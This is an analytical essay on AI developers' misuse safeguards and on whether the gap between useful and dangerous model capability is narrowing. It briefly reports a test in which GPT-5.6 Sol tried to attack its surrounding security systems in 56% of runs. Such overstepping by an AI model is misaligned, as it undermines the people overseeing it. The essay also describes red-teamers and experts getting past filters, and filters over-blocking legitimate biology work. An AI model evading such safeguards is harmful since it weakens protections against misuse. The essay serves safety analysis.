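Complaints grew when Anthropic restricted more of biology on a stronger model. Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, is a public version of Mythos with extra guardrails. The next day, The News International's *Why Anthropic’s Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (2026) reported that the restrictions also applied to elementary questions. In August Anthropic adjusted the filters. In its own tests, the system then downgraded its service on 85% fewer biology questions, according to IT之家's *Anthropic优化Claude Fable 5模型生物安全机制，减少85%误拦截* (2026), a Chinese news story.

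That was a large improvement for students and curious members of the public. Professionals gained less, because Fable 5 still restricted requests about professional biological research and drug development. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) lists virology and toxicology among the fields that remained off limits.

Anthropic's filters had therefore become more accurate, but the company was using them to block much more. Fable 5's extra ability in toxicology was of very little use to a toxicologist without special access. A model without safeguards may become useful as it improves, but no improvement will make a model useful for a task that its filters block. The toxicologist may do better with a weaker model that has fewer restrictions.

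### Access for trusted users

Companies can make a restricted model more useful by loosening the restrictions for some users. Under ASL-3, Anthropic exempts selected customers from some of its filters after staff check that the organisation is legitimate, has followed the usage rules and has adequate security. It still monitors these customers and can turn the filters back on.

OpenAI has a larger programme. In April 2026 it introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for research in biology, drug discovery and medicine. In May it announced Rosalind Biodefense, which gives trusted institutions access for work such as developing vaccines, diagnostics and early-warning systems. *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (OpenAI, 2026) lists intended users including national laboratories, public-health teams, academic groups, companies and biosecurity non-profits. Governments have a separate access route. OpenAI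 can narrow or withdraw access, and it does not allow dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new or stronger abilities.

The plan includes measuring both the risks and the benefits, but it contains no results yet. It also favours institutions with the expertise and governance to use the models well, so a graduate student in a small laboratory or a scientist without an institution may find it hard to qualify.

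OpenAI took a similar approach to the risk of hacking by giving only selected testers and defenders fuller access to Astra. This lets people who repair software use abilities that OpenAI considers too dangerous to give to everyone.

Trusted access makes safety depend on how well the company judges people. This is hard in biology because the trained scientists most likely to qualify are also the people models seem to help most. Researchers who would hide their identities to use Claude, as some in Anthropic's misuse cases did, also have a motive to lie to get an exemption or to use someone else's. Anthropic considered such attempts unlikely to succeed, partly because it watches for stolen access keys.

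### Did safeguards widen the usable range?

Anthropic and OpenAI were both able to sell widely the models they could not confirm were safe in 2025, and both went on to sell much stronger ones. Anthropic still protected Claude Opus 4.6 with real-time filters, monitoring after use, access controls and rewards for finding weaknesses. OpenAI released Astra despite its Critical hacking ability.

Without safeguards, the companies' own policies would have kept these models off the market. Safeguards therefore gave programmers, mathematicians and most other users access to a wide range of capabilities with few drawbacks.

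It is harder to show that the safeguards kept anyone safe. Suppose an unprotected Opus 4 would have had a 2% chance of contributing to an attack in its first year. Even if the filters did nothing, there would be a 98% chance of no such attack. A year without one is therefore weak evidence that the filters work. We would also see no such attack if Opus 4 had never been dangerous.

Nobody got the new filter system that Cunningham and colleagues describe to answer all eight test questions in the detail an unprotected model would give, despite more than 1,700 hours of attempts. But experts working outside the reward programme did get past a slightly earlier version, with substantial effort. Such filters seem to make misuse slow and difficult for most people, but they can't be relied on to stop a determined expert.

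Filters also work only when they are on. Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its biological filters off, and during those chats the model's danger was much closer to that of a model without safeguards.

### Stolen models

A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters, monitoring or account bans. Anthropic's ASL-3 security is meant to stop most thieves, but not state programmes that specifically target the company, nor about ten other groups with similar resources.

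Anthropic justified this exclusion by arguing that a model at the ASL-3 level would not meaningfully increase the harm such groups could do. That was reasonable for Opus 4, because Anthropic had ruled out that it would substantially help state weapons programmes. The argument is weaker for Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic said could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. As models become useful to more capable attackers, security has to stop more capable thieves, and Anthropic's filters do not help prevent theft.

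### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download and modify them without having to steal them. The developer may not add safeguards, and users can often remove them if it does. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote to its ASL-3 standard that a model might be unable to pass the required safeguard tests if the company released its weights.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. For each open-weight model, he found the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on an index combining many tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days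 earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives similar figures from other measures: an average of about four months on Epoch AI's index, and 4.4 months when Mozilla compared the length of tasks models could complete.

These estimates may not apply to dangerous abilities. The indexes measure general capability, and a model can match another overall while being much worse at virology. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Mozilla points out that one major index scores the restricted version of Fable 5 that customers receive. If those restrictions lower its score, an open-weight model can match the restricted version while still being behind the unrestricted one. All these effects are hard to measure, but the last two would make the true lag in unrestricted capability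 longer than the published one.

Even so, one company's safeguards offer limited protection when downloadable models are only three to six months behind. If the lag in biology has been about as long as the lag in general capability, anyone could download a model as capable as Opus 4 before the end of 2025. After that, Anthropic's filters could still stop people from misusing Claude, but a determined person could use a less protected model instead, as the platform operator in the chikungunya case did.

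The delay still helps if people use it to improve their defenses. A software company can fix many flaws in three months, especially if defenders get a model like Astra before attackers get an equivalent without safeguards. The same three months help less in biology, because vaccines, laboratory controls and disease surveillance usually take much longer to improve.

Amodei's answer to competition is a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices attract staff and customers, pushing others to copy them. This may persuade other companies to add filters to the models they host. It helps less with open-weight models, because their developers cannot enforce a filter after publication. Amodei also wants legislation that would require testing and limit the pace of development.

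### Anthropic's pause in November 2026

In late 2026, Anthropic's safeguards limited what it would release. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until it could improve its filters against misuse. He wrote that the filters "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

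Johnson's article conflates this pause with a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) keeps the training delay separate and explains that it did not affect models already on sale. Fable 5.2, for example, remained available. The release pause has no fixed end because it depends on the filters. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also describes the release pause as applying to general release.

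This pause harmed users more than the 2025 filters did, because a biology filter mostly affects biologists, while withholding a model also affects programmers, mathematicians and everyone else who would never have triggered the filter. Anthropic could have tried releasing the new models with much broader restrictions, as it had done with Fable 5. It presumably doubted that its filters would catch enough dangerous requests, though it may also have worried about blocking too many harmless ones.

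Anthropic had models that were more useful than those on sale, but it was not confident that they were below the danger level, even with safeguards. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the training delay, and he did not claim that anyone had shown the withheld models to be dangerous in customers' hands. He also presented the company's restraint as a demonstration of the principles he wanted in law, so the pause was partly an argument to governments and competitors, though a more expensive one to make by giving up months of sales than by adding a cheap filter.

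Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. One danger inside a company is that the model takes harmful actions on its own, which filters against customer misuse would not have prevented. For Carlsmith's plan to use AI for safety research, this temporary limit on internal use may matter more than the pause on sales. Researchers can use an unreleased model to work on alignment, but only if the company trusts the model enough to give it to them.

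## Does the uncertainty show that the gap is narrowing?

By late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had expressed doubts about more models and more kinds of danger than in 2025, and Anthropic was holding new models back. It is tempting to conclude that the gap between useful and dangerous AI is closing. But people who say that the gap is narrowing may mean any of four things:

- Models have moved closer to the danger level.
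- The gap between the useful level and the danger level is small.
- That gap is shrinking.
- The range of useful models that testers can certify as safe is shrinking.

A precautionary activation of safeguards is good evidence that testers can certify less than before, and some evidence that models have moved closer to the danger level. It is weak evidence that the gap between useful and dangerous AI is small, and almost no evidence that the gap is shrinking, because comparing a model with a danger threshold does not show where the useful level lies.

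As models become more capable, they get closer to any fixed danger level they haven't yet reached, whether or not anyone tests for danger. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale of general ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 (March 2023) scores about 126 on it, Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) scores 143, and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) scores more than 162. This progress doesn't narrow the gap between the level at which AI becomes useful and the level at which it becomes dangerous.

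### What testers can certify

As before, let U be the useful level and D the danger level. Testers never know a model's capability exactly, so let s be their margin of error. They can certify a model as safe only if its measured capability plus s is below D. The useful models they can certify therefore lie between U and D − s, a range of D − U − s points.

If U is 100, D is 120 and s is 5, the range is 15 points wide. If the tests become less informative and s rises to 15, the range shrinks to 5 points, although the true gap is still 20. If s exceeds the gap, every useful model will get a "cannot rule out" result, including models well below D. A company in that position would have doubts about each new release and could easily believe the gap had closed.

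Saturated tests and vague thresholds both raise s. When a threshold is vague, testers don't know exactly where D is, so they have to allow for its lowest plausible value. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it had found its capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". In the same month it wrote that confidently ruling out its AI research threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult", according to its log of policy changes. Both statements describe a shrinking certifiable range, but Anthropic did not claim that the useful and dangerous levels had moved.

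Even a clear verdict can leave wide uncertainty about how close a model is to the threshold. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new kind of biological or chemical weapon. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed that this was probably right but found the evidence thin. The verdict may have depended on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. In one automated test of RNA sequence design, the model could use a million tokens (short pieces of text), which would cost about $50 at the price of a similar model. The review estimated that the human participants had two to ten times the resources. If a bigger budget would have raised the model's score, the model was closer to the threshold than it appeared.

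Published error ranges can also be too narrow. OpenAI calculated the ranges for ChatGPT agent by resampling the model's repeated attempts at the same questions. This method captures how much the model's answers vary between attempts, but not how much the result might change with other questions. OpenAI warned that the method could understate the uncertainty for small tests.

Doubt began at different levels of capability on Epoch AI's index, whereas it would begin at about the same level each time if it reliably began at a fixed distance from the danger level. Anthropic could not clear Opus 4, at 143.0 points, but it cleared Sonnet 4, at 142.3, and five months later Claude Haiku 4.5, at 143.0. OpenAI placed o3, at 147.1, below its own biological threshold and treated GPT-5, at 150.0, as High. Taking the first doubt as the danger level would put that level at 143 using Anthropic's decisions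 and between 147 and 150 using OpenAI's, for nearly the same danger. The index measures general ability, and Opus 4 may have been better at biology than Haiku 4.5. That would explain Anthropic's decisions, but it would also make general ability a poor guide to where the danger begins.

### How long it takes to cross the gap

The gap between U and D can stay the same size and still leave people less time before models cross it. If a particular kind of research and a particular kind of attack require the same skills next year as this year, U and D stay where they are. But the better developers get at improving models, the sooner their models get from U to D.

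Nobody has measured the gap between a useful and a dangerous level on Epoch AI's index, but suppose it is 10 points wide. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate models would cross the gap in about 8.6 months, and at twice that rate in about 4.3 months.

The margin of error shortens that time even if the true gap stays at 10 points. If testers have to stop certifying models 3 points below the danger level, only 7 points are left, which is six months of progress at the present rate and three at double the rate. If the margin grows to 6 points and the rate doubles, testers can certify models for only about seven weeks.

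Progress sped up once, in 2024. The best models without long reasoning improved by only 6 points a year, so they would have needed 20 months to cross the same gap. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* dates the change somewhat earlier, to April 2024, and estimates that the rate rose from about 8 points a year to 15. On either estimate, the time to cross a fixed gap fell by about half or more before Anthropic or OpenAI took any of the precautions discussed here.

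The rate was fairly steady from then until mid-2026. Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, when Epoch AI's trend line for record-setting reasoning models was at 162.0. A fixed gap therefore took about as long to cross in mid-2026 as in mid-2025, even though the companies expressed many more doubts in 2026. If METR's October 2026 assessment that the pace of progress at Anthropic had possibly doubled is right and applies to the leading models generally, the time needed to cross the gap has since halved again.

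That second halving could itself count as a danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says a company's models reach the AI research threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI, for reasons that plausibly include automated research. The speed-up of 2024 probably would not qualify, because it coincided with the rise of reasoning models and not with the automation of research.

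Carlsmith worries that developers might cross even a wide sweet spot in a few months. Slower progress would address this worry without widening the gap, because it would give developers more time in the sweet spot.

### What could move the levels themselves

The levels of capability at which a model becomes useful or dangerous can change, because what the model has to do depends on the tools, services and defences around it.

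Supporting software can greatly improve what an existing model achieves. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique of Anthropic's testing, notes that Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speed-up in an experimental setup on a task where Anthropic's threshold was 100-fold. Someone could build such a setup after a company has tested and released the model. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) considers agents that plan, remember and operate specialised software for biological design. Ho and Berg note that one could expect such design tools to have more effect on the worst possible harm, while language models mainly spread existing abilities to more people.

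Better tools lower the model capability needed for both attacks and research. In the example above, if they reduce both levels by 10 points, the gap is still 20. If they reduce D by 15 and U by only 5, it falls to 10. To know whether the gap is narrowing, we would need to know whether a tool helps attackers more than it helps researchers, and we can't learn that from uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous.

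Cheaper laboratory services could also change the gap. In Hong and colleagues' trial, nearly all the novices failed at assembling DNA. If a company did that step for them, a weaker model might be enough to help a novice complete the rest, so the danger level would fall. Biologists who used the service would also need less from a model, so the useful level would fall too. If the company checked its customers and their orders carefully, it could lower the useful level while leaving the danger level nearly unchanged, which would widen the gap.

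Stronger defences raise the level of capability at which a model becomes dangerous. In hacking, OpenAI's threshold partly accounts for this, because its definition of Critical refers to hardened systems, and engineers keep hardening them. Once software makers repair the flaws that Astra found, a later model will have to find different ones. Training may also raise the level for harms that an AI system could cause without a malicious user. OpenAI gave two models very hard hacking tasks, along with tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding security systems instead. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of tests, while the more capable Astra never did. OpenAI modelled these tests on a known incident, so they are weaker evidence of how models would behave when faced with temptations nobody has foreseen. They still show that a more capable model can be less likely to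 attempt a particular kind of harm.

A company can also move its threshold by rewriting it. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic later conceded that readers could take this to mean doubling researchers' productivity. The median respondent in its February survey had reported such a doubling, so on that reading Opus 4.6 might have been at the threshold. In April 2026 Anthropic specified that it meant the pace of progress in AI capabilities as a whole, which is harder to double, and described the change as a clarification. For anyone who had used the looser reading, the new wording moved the threshold further away, even though the model had not changed.

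The choice of scale matters too. If we measure models by the computing power used to train them, the amounts needed for a useful model and for a dangerous one both tend to fall as training methods improve. In its proposals for legislation, Anthropic (2026) noted that the computation needed to train a dangerous model may fall. That would let more developers build one, which is a serious problem. But if the computation needed for a useful model falls by the same proportion, the ratio between the two stays the same.

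### The case for narrowing

The best argument that the gap is narrowing combines three observations. Small improvements add up until a model crosses a threshold that no single improvement seemed large enough to reach. Doubts have spread from biology to hacking and AI research. Once models reach one threshold, companies soon become unsure whether models have reached the next. The table lists the main dates.

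| Date | Model | Danger | Company's position | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Opus 4 | Novices making known weapons | Could not rule out | Unresolved |
| August 2025 | Deep Think | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Could not rule out | Below the threshold |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Novices making known weapons | Treated as High | Unresolved |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | Hacking, High | Treated as High | No clear finding |
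| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | AI research | Below, but harder to show | Threshold replaced |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 | New kinds of weapon | Below, but much less clearly | Later models also judged below |
| August 2026 | Astra | Hacking, Critical | Could not rule out | Critical |

Every row in the table compares a model with a danger level, so the table is evidence that models are moving closer to danger. We can't use it to calculate the gap between useful and dangerous levels, because no row compares the two.

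Small improvements add up, and OpenAI was right to worry about them, but they also make a model more useful. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that Anthropic described its unreleased Model 2 as a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks. If a series of such improvements takes a model past a useful level and then past a dangerous one, the number of improvements between the two levels depends on how large each one is as well as on the size of the gap.

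The spread of doubt is more impressive, but the doubts are not three independent pieces of evidence. A January 2026 headline in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that benchmark scores are well correlated, even across domains, so a general rise in ability would bring models closer to several thresholds at once. When OpenAI tightened controls on Astra, it also cited its June 2025 preparations in biology and wrote that it was applying the same principle. A company that has learned to act on doubt in one field is likely to do so sooner in another.

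Doubts also depend on which dangers a company has set thresholds for. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report by a reader interested in cybersecurity, notes that hacking is not one of the four dangers in Anthropic's policy and has no formal rating. Yet the commentator considers it the biggest reason for changes in the report. A count of Anthropic's official doubts would leave hacking out.

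The order in which companies expressed doubts is also a poor guide to the order in which models became dangerous. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to extort data from 17 organisations in a month. By November 2025, Anthropic had found a Chinese state-sponsored group using AI to do 80% to 90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign. OpenAI first treated a model as High in hacking in February 2026. The earlier attacks may not have reached the scale of harm that OpenAI's threshold covers, but they did more damage than anything traced to a model in biology, the field where companies first expressed formal doubts.

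The spread of doubt to more kinds of danger can narrow the certifiable range, because developers usually build one model for many purposes and can call it safe without extra safeguards only if it is clearly below every danger level. The lowest value of D − s therefore sets the limit for the whole model. But doubts about biology had already eliminated that range for the leading models in 2025, so later doubts about hacking could not reduce it further. Those later doubts did lead companies to restrict security work as well as virology.

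OpenAI's doubt about High capability in hacking came six months before its doubt about Critical capability, so companies that wait for the first warning may have about half a year to prepare for the second. But this is the time between two levels of danger. Programmers found models useful long before either level, so we would need other evidence to show that the gap between useful and dangerous AI is small for hacking.

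### The case against narrowing

The sceptical argument is that the tests are saturated, adding safeguards takes little effort, companies set their thresholds cautiously, and they keep selling useful models. Each of these points explains only some of the precautions.

Saturation makes s larger, so doubts could increase while the gap stayed the same. But saturation can't explain Astra, whose attacks worked on real software. It also happened partly because models improved enough to pass the tests, which made the tests uninformative. A sceptic who relies on saturation therefore has to accept that models have become more capable and have probably moved closer to the danger level.

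The low burden of precautions is a good explanation for the filters on Opus 4 but a poor one for OpenAI's treatment of Astra. OpenAI slowed the model's development (Constantin, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, 2026), then released it with safeguards that it expected to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend". The checks could interrupt long tasks or work with no obvious connection to hacking. OpenAI also acknowledged that the limits would stop some agencies and businesses from finding their own weaknesses (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). But even precautions this disruptive are not evidence about where the model became useful.

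Cautious thresholds make the gap look smaller than it is, but they can't by themselves make it appear to shrink. If a company always sets its threshold 10 points below the true danger level, the apparent gap is 10 points too small every year, and the error cancels when we compare years. A sceptic who attributes the apparent narrowing to caution would have to show that companies have become more cautious over time, which is hard to check because Anthropic dropped its numerical safety buffer in 2024.

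Continued sales are the sceptic's weakest evidence, because companies sold the models with safeguards and D is the level at which a model without safeguards becomes dangerous. Fable 5 scored over 19 points higher than Opus 4 on Epoch AI's index, so companies have sold models far beyond the level at which Anthropic's doubts began, but those models could have passed D long ago.

The sceptic's explanations are good enough to show that more doubts don't necessarily mean a smaller gap, but they are not evidence that the gap is stable. If tools or services have been helping attackers more than researchers, the gap could have been shrinking since 2025 without affecting the companies' decisions in any distinctive way.

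### What would show real narrowing

To detect narrowing, researchers would have to measure both ends of the gap more than once. They would choose one kind of useful work and one danger, and set a numerical level of success for each. For example, they might ask how capable a model must be to halve the time a trained biologist needs for a particular project, and how capable it must be to triple a novice's chance of completing a harmless stand-in for dangerous laboratory work. They would then test models of varying capability on both, and repeat the tests a year or two later with the same definitions but the tools and services available by then.

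The measurements would also need to be fairly precise. Suppose researchers can measure each level to within 3 points, and the errors are independent. The error in the gap is then the square root of 3² + 3², or about 4.2 points, and the error in the change between two gaps is about 6 points. The researchers could detect a fall in the gap from 20 points to 10, but not from 20 to 15.

A simpler experiment would give novices in 2027 the same version of Opus 4 that novices had in 2025, along with newer tools and laboratory services. Any extra help it provided could not come from improvements to the model. If novices with the model did clearly better than in the earlier trial, and improved more than novices without it, that would suggest the danger level had fallen. Researchers could run the same comparison with biologists doing legitimate work to see whether the useful level had fallen as far.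 Governments or independent funders would probably have to pay for it, since companies have little reason to study such an old model.

Testers can reduce s in the meantime. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 want Anthropic to publish how scores change as a model gets more computing power, recruit more experts, and let outside assessors see the unpublished evidence. Testers can use a smaller margin if scores level off well below the threshold, but they need a larger one if scores are still climbing when the budget runs out. With a smaller s, companies could certify more useful models as safe even if the gap had not changed, and they would raise fewer false alarms about the rest.
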